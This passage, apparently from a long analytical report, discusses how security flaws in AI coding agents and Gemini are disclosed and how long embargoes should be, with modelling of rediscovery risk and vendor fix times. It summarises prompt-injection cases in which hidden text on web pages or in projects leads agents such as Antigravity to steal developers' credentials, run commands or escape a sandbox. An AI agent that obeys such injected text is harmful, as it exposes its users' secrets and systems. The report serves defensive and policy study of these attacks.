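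After researchers began reporting flaws in Antigravity, Google put up a page of known issues on its site for bug hunters. One of the two entries covered data leaks through indirect prompt injection, and the other covered injected text that makes the agent execute commands while automatic execution is on. Google said it was working on fixes.

Vendors rarely announce an unfixed flaw themselves. The vendor's page warned users who read it, but it was on a site meant for researchers. It also left finders little reason to delay publication, because they had no reward to lose and the vendor had already made the general weakness public.

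Google's replies to individual finders were less clear. *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (Willison, 2025) quotes a finder who reported a leak through images and was told that it was intended behaviour. Yet Google's own page described such leaks as a problem it meant to fix.

#### Publishing without a report

The security company PromptArmor published a complete attack on Antigravity without first reporting it to Google. In its demonstration, a web page with instructions in tiny type made the agent collect a developer's credentials and send them to an attacker through Antigravity's browser tool. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, discussed in Willison's post of the same name, explains that the company did this because Google had already told users about the risk of such leaks.

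Antigravity warns people about data leaks when they first open it. PromptArmor argues that the warning can't protect them, because the recommended settings let the agent decide when to ask for approval, and the product encourages people to run several agents in the background. This argument strongly supports telling the public, but it gives little reason to do so without telling Google.

A vendor may know about a general risk without knowing every mistake that makes it worse, and PromptArmor had found two. The agent got around a setting that was supposed to keep it away from private files, and the default list of sites that the browser could visit included one where anyone can set up an address and record what visitors send to it. Google could have removed that site from the list without solving prompt injection. The known-issues page also excluded the browser agent, at least in the wording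 that another security company copied at the time, so Google had not clearly declined reports about it. Emailing Google a few days before publication would have taken PromptArmor very little effort.

Vendors have encouraged this attitude, though. Rehberger once showed Anthropic that a web page could get the company's computer-controlling agent to download and run malware. Anthropic closed the report because its disclaimer already covered the risk. If vendors close reports about risks they have already warned about, some finders will not send them.

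#### A refusal that lasted less than a day

Mindgard, another security company, found a different flaw in Antigravity within a day of the launch. A malicious project could leave behind a command that ran every time Antigravity started, even after the user uninstalled and reinstalled it. According to Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025), the company reported the flaw on 19 November, and Google closed the report on 21 November as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", although the reason Google gave in its message was that it already knew about the issue. The message also pointed to the known-issues page.

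Mindgard replied, correctly, that neither entry fitted. The flaw didn't depend on leaking data, and it worked with automatic execution off. Google had specifically asked on the page for reports of problems in that configuration. It reopened the ticket the same day.

Mindgard published the flaw, including the full payload, on 25 November, six days after reporting it. It wrote that Google was deliberately leaving the flaw unfixed. That would have been fair on the morning of the 21st, but the ticket was reopened that day. Later on the 25th, Google told Mindgard that it had filed a bug with the product team, which would decide whether to fix it. The publicity may well have prompted this, although the reopened ticket could have led to it anyway. Mindgard's post, last updated on 8 December, doesn't mention a decision.

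Mindgard also noticed that Google had expanded the entry on data leaks from one route to several without announcing the change. Mindgard said the new wording still didn't cover its flaw, so the change was hardly an attempt to dismiss the report. But a vendor that uses such a page to reject reports should date its changes, because otherwise finders can't prove what the page covered when they submitted their reports.

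Other vendors also refuse reports like these. *Takedown* (2025), an academic study of coding agents, describes 15 flaws that its researchers reported to vendors. Two were duplicates, and vendors fixed two others, which have CVE numbers. Vendors dismissed some findings as intended behaviour, largely because the user has to start the attack, for instance by downloading someone else's code. The researchers answer that downloading code and searching the web are ordinary uses of a coding agent.

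#### A report that stayed private until the fix

Pillar Security's report on Antigravity went much more smoothly. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a file-search tool that passed text to another program without checking it, so injected instructions could turn a search into a command. The attack worked even in Secure Mode, Antigravity's strictest setting.

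Pillar reported the flaw on 7 January 2026, according to Lisichkin's timeline, though CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* (2026) gives the date as 6 January. Google accepted the report on 24 January, fixed the flaw on 28 February and awarded a bounty on 26 March. Pillar published the full details, including a working attack, on 20 April.

The fix took 52 days, and users then had another 51 to update. Everyone involved followed the norms of coordinated disclosure, but the other Antigravity researchers might not have got the same result by waiting. Pillar had found an ordinary programming mistake with a well-known remedy, and Google accepted the report instead of calling it a known issue. Google had also had seven weeks since the launch to get used to such reports.

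### The Gemini API keys

An API key is a string that a program sends with its requests to identify the customer's project. For years, Google told developers that keys for services such as Google Maps weren't secret and could appear in a web page's public code. Leon explains in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that this advice became dangerous because a project's existing keys could start working for Gemini when anyone in the project switched on the Gemini API. Google didn't warn the project's owner. A stranger could then copy a key from a web page and use it to read files the owner had uploaded to Gemini and run up charges.

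Leon's company, Truffle Security, searched an archive of public web pages and found 2,863 such keys. Their owners included banks, security companies and Google itself. The report to Google went as follows:

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | 0 | Truffle Security reports the flaw |
| 25 November | 4 | Google judges the behaviour intended |
| 1 December | 10 | Examples from Google's own websites get the report more attention |
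| 2 December | 11 | Google reclassifies it as a bug, raises the severity and asks for the list of keys |
| 12 December | 21 | Google begins restricting exposed keys and promises a root-cause fix before the disclosure date |
| 13 January 2026 | 53 | Google classifies the flaw as a privilege escalation, meaning that it gives someone more access than they should have |
| 2 February | 73 | Google is still working on the root-cause fix |
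| 19 February | 90 | The deadline passes |
| 25 February | 96 | Truffle Security publishes |
| 7 May | 167 | Google starts blocking dormant keys |
| 19 June | 210 | Gemini starts rejecting unrestricted keys |

Truffle Security waited 96 days before publishing, and Google made the main change 114 days later. Waiting for that change would have extended the embargo to seven months. Google had a good reason for needing so long, since a sudden change to its keys could have broken many working websites and apps. But customers could protect themselves without Google's change by checking whether Gemini was switched on, looking for public keys that worked with it, and replacing them. A warning about an unfixed flaw in a hosted assistant often leaves users little to do except be careful, but this one came with a complete remedy, which makes this the strongest case for publishing on time.

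Google's first measures were useful but incomplete. It used Truffle Security's list to improve its own search for leaked keys and blocked some of those keys from accessing Gemini. After publication, Google told The Stack for *Banks*, a news report on the findings, that it had worked with the researchers "to address the issue" and was blocking leaked keys. Readers could easily have concluded that the problem was solved, but the fix for the root cause was still four months away.

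Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) reports that new keys made in Google's AI Studio now work only with Gemini by default, and that a key created for Maps no longer becomes a Gemini key when someone switches on another service. Google planned to stop accepting the old type of key for Gemini by September 2026.

#### What the large bills can prove

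Between February and June, Truffle Security heard from people who had received large bills. A developer in its online community said an attacker had run up $1 million in charges. A small business owner in Canada wrote about a $10,000 bill, and a developer on Reddit reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours after a Gemini key was stolen.

These stories don't show whether publishing before the fix led to more thefts. The write-up showed anyone how to use a public key, and the attack takes no skill. But it also gave victims a name for what had happened and someone to tell, so more of them would have come forward after February even if the number of thefts had stayed the same. Nobody has published a count of thefts from before then to compare. The stories also don't establish how each attacker got the key. Thieves steal Gemini keys in other ways too, and the $82,000 case may have had nothing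 to do with an old Maps key.

The benefits are even harder to see. A company that read the write-up in February and replaced its keys may have avoided a large loss, but nobody can count that loss because there was no bill for the company to post on Reddit.

Google could use its records to help determine whether publication caused, revealed or limited the harm. Those records should show how many Gemini requests came each day from keys that had previously served only other products. If the number jumped on 25 February, attackers probably learned something new from publication, but if it had been climbing since the autumn, they already knew. A fall in exposed keys during March would suggest that owners had acted on the warning. Without such figures, the bills show only that the flaw could be expensive.

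### What to print and what to leave out

All of these write-ups disclosed that a flaw existed and explained roughly how it worked. They differed in whether they included a working attack and what they told users to do:

| Write-up | Flaw at publication | Working attack | Advice to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline (Rehberger) | Open | Core withheld | Require approval before Cline reads files |
| Windsurf (Rehberger) | Open | Withheld | Press the vendor for a fix |
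| Windsurf (Tenable) | Open | Printed | None |
| Cline's releases (adnanthekhan) | Open | Printed | Switch off automatic updates |
| Antigravity (Rehberger) | Open | Withheld | Approve commands by hand, disable dangerous tools |
| Antigravity (PromptArmor) | Open | Printed | None |
| Antigravity (Mindgard) | Open | Printed | Check one settings file and delete it if malicious |
| Antigravity (Lisichkin) | Fixed | Printed | None |
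| Gemini API keys (Leon) | Partly mitigated | Printed, without the list of keys | Find and replace exposed keys |

Announcing that a flaw exists helps people who can stop using the product or the risky feature, though even a hint may help a capable attacker find it. Explaining how the flaw works helps more people, because security staff can watch for the attack and developers of similar tools can check their own. Rehberger's posts on Windsurf gave Google three months to test for those flaws before it launched Antigravity, though Google doesn't seem to have made much use of them.

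The payload is most useful to people who want to reproduce the attack, including other researchers, customers testing their own defences, and criminals who prefer using an existing attack to developing their own.

Withholding the payload protects users more when the payload is difficult to write. Leaking data through an image is an old trick, and Rehberger notes in his slides that the same injected text often works on several agents, so an attacker may be able to reuse an example from another product. Running commands in Antigravity was harder because the models refused obviously malicious requests, and Rehberger needed what he calls "a few tricks" to get past them. He withheld those tricks, which were the difficult part of the attack.

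The attack using API keys had no difficult part. Anyone who understood that a Maps key might give access to Gemini knew how to attack, and Leon couldn't warn the keys' owners without explaining that. He did leave out the list of 2,863 keys. The archive is public, so other people could repeat the search, but that would take work, and Google had time to restrict the listed keys first.

Tenable and PromptArmor gave users no advice, which is odd because advice is the only part of a write-up that helps users without also helping attackers. Some precautions work even if the vendor never fixes the flaw. Willison suggests letting coding agents see only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little. PromptArmor could have added a sentence telling users to remove the recording site from the browser's default list.

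When a researcher withholds the payload, outsiders can't confirm the finding, which makes it easier for the vendor to play it down. Outsiders also can't test the eventual fix. The researcher can reduce these problems by showing the attack on video, as Rehberger did for Windsurf and Antigravity, and by releasing the payload later. Rehberger marked several of his redactions as temporary, and he published the Amp payload once the fix was out, when customers could use it to check their own copies.

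## How long the wait should be

In November 2026, Google's Project Zero and Anthropic both decided that the conventional 90-day wait, which predates AI tools that find flaws, had become too long. Whether they are right depends mainly on how fast attackers rediscover flaws and how much faster vendors can fix them.

### A model with two costs

Suppose attackers find a particular flaw independently at a steady rate of *r* per day. The chance that at least one of them finds it within *T* days is

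1 − e^(−rT)

While the risk is small, this is roughly *r* times *T*, so doubling the wait doubles the risk.

If the chance is 5% over 90 days, *r* is about 0.00057, or about one discovery every five years. If AI tools raise *r* tenfold, the chance over 90 days rises to about 40%, and shortening the wait to 30 days lowers it to about 16%.

| Wait | Original rate | Ten times the rate |
|---|---|---|
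| 30 days | 1.7% | 16% |
| 45 days | 2.5% | 23% |
| 60 days | 3.4% | 29% |
| 90 days | 5% | 40% |

To get back to a 5% risk at the higher rate, a finder would have to publish after nine days.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *r* for flaws in AI products. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what AI can do in vulnerability research, cites an older estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of secretly held flaws each year. That is about 1.4% over 90 days, so the 5% in the example is high for the years before AI.

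Publishing before the fix creates the opposite problem. If the fix takes *F* days and the finder publishes on day *T*, users face a public flaw for *F* − *T* days. Suppose a fix takes 60 days and others rediscover the flaw at the higher rate. If the finder waits for the fix, attackers will know of the flaw for about nine of those days on average. If the finder publishes on day 30 and the vendor keeps the same pace, the average is about 32 days, nearly all of them after publication. Publishing on day 30 reduces the danger only if it makes the vendor finish by about day 37.

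This calculation assumes that every attacker knows about the flaw from the day of publication and that users do nothing to protect themselves. Both assumptions are too pessimistic in some cases. Early publication looks much better when users can remove the danger themselves, as the owners of exposed Gemini API keys could. But in general, people who set a deadline are counting on it to make the vendor work faster.

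### The deadlines of November 2026

Silvanovich announced Project Zero's new policy on 13 November and called it "Full X". The team publishes a flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. X started at 90 on the day of the announcement and falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

Under the old "90+30" rule, the details of a flaw fixed on day 85 came out on day 115, but they now come out on day 90. The first step of the new policy lengthens the wait for vendors who work fast. Details of a flaw fixed on day 10 used to come out on day 40, and now come out on day 90 unless the vendor asks for an earlier date.

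Silvanovich's main reason is that language models help attackers find and exploit flaws faster, and make it more likely that several parties will find the same flaw. Models also help attackers work out from a patch what flaw it fixes. She therefore treats the time between patch and attack as zero, an assumption she calls "reasonable, though imperfect", and argues that staying silent for 30 days after a patch creates a false sense of secrecy.

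Her remaining reason is that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with vendors over each one. Arguing about whether a flaw was fixed often took several rounds of messages, particularly when the code ran where the team couldn't see it. Project Zero will still track fixes, but they won't affect the publication date.

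The vendors that receive the most reports from the team raised three objections:

- An immediate cut would hand unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes.
- Vendors would fix flaws with a deadline ahead of more serious ones without.
- Vendors who couldn't possibly meet a deadline might stop trying.

Project Zero responded to these objections by shortening the wait in steps. That deals with the first objection and perhaps the last, but it does not stop vendors from fixing a mild flaw with a deadline before a more serious one without a deadline.

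The policy has few exceptions. Flaws that attackers are already using keep their seven-day deadline. Project Zero will publish early if the vendor asks, and may do so if someone else has made the details public. It also reserves the right to make rare exceptions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws. According to Google Project Zero (2019), that embargo lasted 216 days, and the team had extended deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases.

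Anthropic followed three days later. It uses its Claude models to look for flaws in other people's software, mostly open-source projects, and had allowed 90 days. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reduces this to 30 days for high- or critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

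| Policy | If there is no fix | If there is a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 | Day 90, or up to 14 days later if a fix is close | 30 days after the fix |
| Project Zero, 13 November 2026 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, 2 February 2027 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Project Zero, 3 January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | Day 90 | Full details 45 days after the fix |
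| Anthropic, 1 January 2027 | Day 30 for serious flaws, day 45 for others | Full details 30 days after the fix |

Anthropic's deadlines are more flexible than Project Zero's. The company's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension for a maintainer who is making progress, and lets Anthropic adjust deadlines for unusually complex fixes. Anthropic also expects to agree on longer periods for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. The new deadlines don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed.

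The two policies treat severity differently. Silvanovich argues that it should not affect the deadline, because a serious flaw is no easier for an attacker to find than a mild one. The model partly supports her view, since severity makes each day of exposure worse both before and after publication and so doesn't favour either a short or a long wait. Severity still matters because vendors have limited staff. If every fix is due on the same day, the deadline doesn't help them decide what to do first, whereas Anthropic's split at least puts the serious flaws first.

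They also disagree on the period after a patch. Silvanovich's argument about working backwards from a patch is strongest for open-source projects, whose patches anyone can read, and most of Anthropic's reports go to such projects. Anthropic still waits 30 days before it gives full details. The delay helps against attackers who wait for somebody else to explain the flaw, though there may be fewer of them now that a model can explain it.

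OpenAI has taken a third approach, which sets no fixed waiting period. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a plan OpenAI published in October for critical flaws in very widely used software. The software's maintainers first confirm the flaw and prepare a fix, partly by having models look for ways around it. They then give a head start to organisations that can protect many users, involve governments, inform more people as the plans settle, and help operators after the patch is out. They reconsider the timing if the flaw leaks, attackers start using it, or work on the fix stalls.

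OpenAI asked outsiders how long such a process should last. Its own example took two months and concerned flaws in PHP, the language behind many websites. One company found one of the flaws with an OpenAI model, and another, Wiz, independently found the same flaw during roughly that period. The example illustrates, in a small way, the risks of waiting too long and too briefly, since the flaw was evidently not hard to rediscover and the fix would not have been ready in 30 days.

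### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

The most direct evidence comes from people who receive reports. Greg KH (April 2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that different groups were reporting the same Linux kernel flaws within the few days it takes to merge a fix. In the same discussion, Bagnall (2026) estimated that people report perhaps a third of the valid flaws in Samba, a file-sharing program, more than once. Bagnall doesn't give a time frame, but if all those duplicates arrived within 90 days, *r* would be about eight times the starting value in the example. A tenfold rise is therefore not absurd, at least for some open-source software.

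These duplicates come from people who report vulnerabilities, but the model's input is the rate at which attackers find the same ones. Attackers may be fewer or may look at different software, and they don't announce what they find. Duplicate reports are still a reasonable warning sign, because both groups use the same tools.

The kernel's experience also shows a weakness in the model, which treats all flaws as equally easy to find. Suppose instead that 40% of flaws are easy and attackers find them within a week, while the other 60% stay hidden for years. Embargoes of 90 days and 30 days would then both fail 40% of the time. Only a wait of a few days would help with the easy flaws, and the shorter deadline gains almost nothing for the hard ones. Reality is presumably somewhere between this case and the model, so cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 reduces the risk less than the table above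 suggests.

Several experiments have tested whether one model finds what another has found. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) tested seven models on a December 2025 version of Windows. Of their 248 findings, 110 still worked on the September 2026 version, so Microsoft had apparently not fixed them. Removing duplicates between models left 70 distinct flaws. In 77 of the 110 cases, another model had looked at the same function by a comparable point in its run. The models evidently search many of the same places, although they don't always find the same flaws.

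In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) asked ten small, cheap models to find 95 flaws in well-known software that the AI system of their company, AISLE, had already found. The best model found 65 in four attempts. An average single attempt found about two thirds of what the same model found in four, and different models missed different flaws, so an attacker who combines a few cheap models will do better than one who relies on a single run. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript but only 31% of those in C.

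However, the researchers had told the models which files to look at, a median of 911 lines of code, whereas a whole project may have hundreds of thousands. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues more generally that finding a known flaw is much easier with a pointer to the right part of the program than in an open search. Even with a pointer, GPT-5.5 found only two of six flaws associated with Anthropic's Mythos model in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2 found none. Stronger models have come out since, so these results are better read as a lower bound on what models can do now.

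#### When attackers have a hint

*Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) reports that about ten minutes after somebody shared a fix for a flaw in an OCaml project, a website was receiving requests that tried to exploit it. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, had expected this to take a few days. He then tested whether his own AI agents could find the flaw. Claude Fable refused, but DeepSeek V4 Pro found it. In a passage quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), he writes that the agents succeeded "just by knowing roughly what it was about" and that he could have been exploiting the flaw well before the patch.

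The ten-minute probes support Silvanovich's view that a public patch reveals the flaw. The test with the agents is harder to interpret because it concerns only one flaw, and without a run in which the agents got no hint, or a false one, it is difficult to say how much the rumour contributed. It also doesn't measure *r*, because attackers have no rumour to start from when an embargo holds. It does show how little has to leak before an embargo stops working, and a leak becomes more likely the longer the embargo lasts and the more people know.

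The result raises a doubt about Project Zero's trial of announcing the vendor and product within about a week of each report. Willis (2025) explains that the trial is meant to help companies that build their products on other companies' code. A chip maker may fix its driver months before the phone makers who use it pass the fix on, and with a public notice they would know to expect one. Willis judged that the notice would not materially help anyone find the flaw.

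That judgement was fair when the search took a skilled person weeks. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list of these reports, includes entries for FreeType, which draws fonts, and openh264, which handles video. An agent can read either library from end to end. An attacker could search such a library without any notice, but the notice shows where a search is likely to find a vulnerability. The judgement still holds for a product as large as Windows.

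### Whether attacks have sped up

If attackers were finding many more flaws during embargoes, more flaws should already be under attack on the day they become public. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) reports 495 flaws newly known to be under attack in the first half of 2026. Of these, 23% had been attacked on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025. About 200 came under attack within 31 days of publication, a similar number to 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws had risen steeply.

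Garrity also collected 1,061 flaws found with AI's help. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws. This is good evidence that flaws found with AI are not unusually dangerous once they are public. The list contains only flaws that defenders found and published, so it doesn't show how many flaws attackers find with AI.

However, Garrity also found that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Lbath and colleagues examined a decade of public records and found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack or from report to fix. The two studies measure different things, and both depend on someone noticing an attack, often months after it happens. Models also improved a lot after June.

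So the records don't yet support the claim that attackers exploit flaws as soon as a patch appears. The claim is more defensible as a planning assumption, particularly for Project Zero, which mostly finds flaws in phones and operating systems that well-funded attackers study closely. Vendors need time to adapt to a shorter deadline, so it would be late to start shortening it once such attacks appear in the statistics.

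### Whether vendors can keep up

The case for a short deadline also requires *F* to fall, and here the evidence is less encouraging. Project Zero's list gives the dates of its 2026 reports up to 3 November. Of those old enough to judge, vendors had fixed the following shares in time:

| Deadline | Reports old enough | Fixed in time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 84 | 18 | 21% |
| 60 days | 74 | 32 | 43% |
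| 90 days | 46 | 37 | 80% |

If vendors kept this pace, in 2028 about 80% of the team's reports would become public without a fix. Project Zero's older argument that publishing unfixed flaws is harmless depended on such cases being rare (about 3% over the ten years to July 2025), so it would no longer hold.

But these vendors were working to a 90-day deadline and had no reason to finish in 30. Project Zero has seen one vendor respond 40% faster over seven years, and another double the frequency of its security updates. Scheduling also causes some of the delay. On 6 October, Samsung closed five reports that were 64 to 77 days old, and on 26 October, Apple closed eight that were 46 to 62 days old. Vendors who release fixes in monthly batches can meet a 30-day deadline only if each fix makes the next batch, so they may have to change how they release fixes as well as write them faster.

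Volunteers who maintain open-source software are less able to speed up. In a May post that Willison quotes, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, wrote that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, received about 20 security reports in ten years and then more than 40 in one month, about three quarters of which needed attention. AI helps these maintainers write fixes, but it also adds to the number of reports they have to handle.

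Most of Anthropic's vulnerability reports have not led to a known patch. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 known patches as of 22 May 2026. By 2 November, the dashboard listed 5,087 reports and 629 patches, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026). The reports made before 22 May were all more than 90 days old by then, and even if all 629 patches were for that group, 967 of those reports had no known patch. Some of them will be false alarms, duplicates, or flaws that maintainers chose not to fix, but many must be real.

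By Garrity's count in July, more than 150 of Anthropic's findings were still unpublished after the deadline in its own policy. He also complained that the company's public ledger of findings had not grown since its launch. The ledger had since grown to 7,349 entries by November, but Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that month that some high- and critical-severity reports were past 90 days. It is giving the maintainers another 30 days before it publishes those reports. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws have already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one.

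Holding back was probably better for users, because publishing hundreds of unfixed flaws at once would have helped attackers far more than volunteers. But a maintainer who sees that nothing happens on day 90 has little reason to expect anything to happen on day 30. How Anthropic handles the overdue reports will therefore test the new policy. If it publishes them, the shorter deadline may change how maintainers work. If it extends them again, the length of the deadline matters much less than Anthropic's discretion to ignore it.

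### What this means for reports to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

Both November policies concern flaws that the companies report to others. Anthropic's policy generally excludes flaws that outside researchers report to Anthropic, which a separate policy covers. Project Zero's policy covers flaws the team finds, including those in Google's products, which it reports through the same procedure as an outsider. Someone who reports a flaw in Gemini still works under Google's general terms, in which Google requests "reasonable notice" without specifying a number of days.

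OpenAI also has separate rules for flaws it finds in third-party software, which it introduced in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025). Its *CVE assignment policy* covers technical vulnerabilities in its own products but directs jailbreaks and other problems of model behaviour to different channels.

The new deadlines don't bind these companies when they receive reports, but they weaken some of their arguments for a longer wait. Rehberger allowed Google 74 to 84 days for Jules. From February 2027, Google will find it hard to call that hasty, because its own team will give everyone else 60 days. Anthropic will have the same difficulty if it asks a researcher for three months, because it has told unpaid maintainers that one month is enough for a serious flaw.

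The companies could fairly reply that the deadlines come with conditions. Silvanovich assumes reproducible reports that demonstrate a real effect, and accepts that vendors may treat poor reports differently. Anthropic supplies a candidate patch where it can and agrees on a pace before sending a large batch of reports. A researcher who reports a prompt injection that works one time in twenty and suggests no fix gives the vendor much less. A 30-day clock could reasonably start once the vendor can reproduce the behaviour, provided the vendor promptly says whether it can.

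Google has a mixed record of fixing reported flaws quickly. Of the six reports on Project Zero's list that were overdue on 3 November, five concerned Android or Google's Pixel phones, and the oldest two dated from 17 March, 231 days earlier. But Google fixed three flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, in 12, 21 and 58 days. Chrome updates itself within days, while phone software goes through much longer testing and release cycles. A hosted assistant should be faster to update than either, because the vendor controls every copy.

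### Deadlines for hosted AI products

The argument about rediscovery also applies to AI products, although most of the evidence for it doesn't. The experiments above gave models source code or a finished program to read. Outsiders have neither for the servers behind Gemini, but they don't need the code to try a prompt injection. In 2025, before the models that worried Project Zero existed, three separate finders reported similar data leaks to Windsurf within 63 days, before any of them had published. Several people found at least part of the Gemini CLI flaw within a month. For these products, *r* may have been high all along, in which case 90 days was already generous.

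A hosted vendor can also check whether attackers have found the flaw. When Wiz showed that anyone allowed to upload code to GitHub could run commands on its servers, GitHub fixed its hosted service within six hours, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec. It then searched its records for an unusual step that the attack triggers and found no sign that anyone else had used the attack. Customers who ran GitHub's software on their own machines still had to install an update. An AI vendor that wants a longer embargo could promise the finder that it will run the same kind of search every week and publish quickly if it finds an attack. Injected text varies more than a bug in ordinary code, so the search would miss some attacks, but it would be better than guessing at *r*.

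Silvanovich's argument about patches applies poorly to hosted assistants, because users install nothing and attackers have no patch to study. Once the fix is live for everybody, there is little reason to wait another 30 days, as in Anthropic's policy, or until day 60 or 90. Publishing immediately would let people check whether anyone had attacked them during the embargo.

By contrast, her administrative reason is stronger for hosted products, because the finder usually can't verify the vendor's fix. The best rule for these products is probably that the finder publishes on the fixed date, or earlier if both sides are satisfied that the fix works.

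The length of *F* depends on where the weakness lies. Anthropic closed a leak in Claude Code in 11 days by changing ordinary code, while Google needed 63 days to stop Gemini's browsing tool from leaking. A 30-day deadline would have given Anthropic ample time but might have rushed Google. If the weakness is in the model itself, a root-cause fix is unrealistic within 30 or even 90 days. Google's products were still vulnerable to invisible text 22 months after the first report.

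Keeping such a weakness secret until the vendor has fixed it isn't a serious option either, because at the higher rate in the example, the chance that an attacker finds it within 18 months is about 95%. The vendors' warning to Project Zero is most convincing for weaknesses of this kind, because a company that can't retrain its model within 30 days may decide that all it can do before the deadline is prepare a press statement.

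A hosted vendor can switch something off within 30 days, and often within one. It can stop an assistant from loading outside images, remove a tool, or require approval for an action, and the change reaches every user at once. Silvanovich already counts temporarily disabling code as one way vendors protect people while they work on a fix. Vendors resist because users lose a feature for a while, and sometimes the feature is worth the risk. Even then, a vendor that leaves it on is choosing to leave people exposed, and those people should know about it.

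For AI products, a finder could reasonably give the vendor 30 days to put a stopgap in place, and agree to wait until day 90 to publish if the vendor does so and reports progress on the underlying weakness. If the vendor has neither a stopgap nor a date for one by day 30, staying silent for another 60 days would protect users only from attackers who haven't found the same few-sentence attack themselves.

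## Flaws that affect several vendors, and protection for those who report them

Most of the cases so far involved one finder and one vendor, but many AI flaws affect several companies. A finder who reports to only one of them leaves the other companies' users exposed. To learn which others are affected, the finder may have to test products whose terms of use forbid such testing.

### How a flaw comes to affect many companies

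An attack on one language model often works on models that other companies trained separately. Researchers call this transfer. Longpre and Appel explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that when one system is susceptible to a kind of flaw, similar systems often are too. For example, FireTail's invisible text worked on Grok and DeepSeek as well as Gemini.

Products may also run on the same model. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* warns that a flaw in one model could reappear unnoticed in dozens of products built on it. The public often doesn't know which model a product uses, so someone who finds a flaw can't list everyone who needs to know about it. Companies also license code to each other, which is how Antigravity came to share flaws with Windsurf.

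The way a flaw spreads determines who can fix it:

| What the companies share | Who can fix the flaw | Whom the finder may miss |
|---|---|---|
| A weakness common to separately trained models | Each developer, for its own model | Developers whose models nobody tested |
| A model that one company hosts | The host, for everyone; each product maker can also limit what the model may do | Products that don't name their model |
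| A model that anyone can download | Each company that runs a copy | Anyone who downloaded it |
| Licensed or copied code | Each company, for its own copy | Later licensees |

### One date for vendors of unequal speed

Once one vendor announces a flaw, attackers can try it on other vendors' products. A vendor may also reveal a flaw just by fixing it. If an assistant suddenly stops loading outside images, an observant attacker can guess what to try on competing assistants.

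Suppose three coding assistants, A, B and C, have the same flaw, and the finder tells all three companies on day 0. Fixing it takes 20 days for A, 55 for B and 130 for C. The last column below uses the higher of the illustrative rates from the discussion of deadlines, at which attackers have a 40% chance of finding a flaw within 90 days.

| Publication | Days that users face a public, unfixed flaw | Chance that attackers find it first |
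|---|---|---|
| Day 20, when A is ready | B 35, C 110 | 11% |
| Day 55, when B is ready | C 75 | 27% |
| Day 90, by custom | C 40 | 40% |
| Day 130, when C is ready | None | 52% |

No publication date suits everyone. If C has very few users, day 55 looks sensible, but if hospitals rely on C, a later date may be better. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* mentions waiting until a "reasonable quorum" of vendors have fixes, which at least prevents one slow company from delaying publication forever. A quorum could mean most of the vendors or most of the users, which may give different dates.

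Telling only A would have been worse for B and C. If A then published on day 20, both would start work that day, and C's users would be exposed to a publicly known flaw for 130 days.

Each additional company told about a flaw is another possible source of a leak. If each has an independent 3% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is about 9% with three companies and about 60% with thirty. Someone who finds a flaw that affects the whole industry therefore can't count on a long embargo.

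### The coordinator and the Vultron model

A coordinator is an organisation that identifies the affected companies, passes the report to them and helps them agree on a date. CERT/CC's *CVD Guide* describes the centre's original task as helping experts communicate and serving as a central point for identifying and correcting flaws. Coordinators rely on persuasion because an embargo is an informal agreement among peers who can each propose, accept or reject a date, according to CERT/CC's *Embargo Management Process Model*.

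*Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) proposes a protocol for cases with several parties, with rules for the messages they exchange and how they should behave. It treats the case with a single vendor as a simpler version of the same process, because so much software now contains other companies' components. In this process, everyone who learns of a flaw keeps asking what to do about it and who else needs to know, until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell.

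Vultron keeps track of three things:

- **The report.** Each participant records its own progress, such as whether it has judged the report valid, put it off or closed it. A may have finished while C is still deciding.
- **The embargo.** The whole case has one embargo, which covers working attacks as well as descriptions of the flaw.
- **The state of the case.** This consists of six yes-or-no facts: whether the vendor knows, whether a fix is ready, whether it is deployed, whether the public knows, whether a working attack is public, and whether anyone has seen real attacks.

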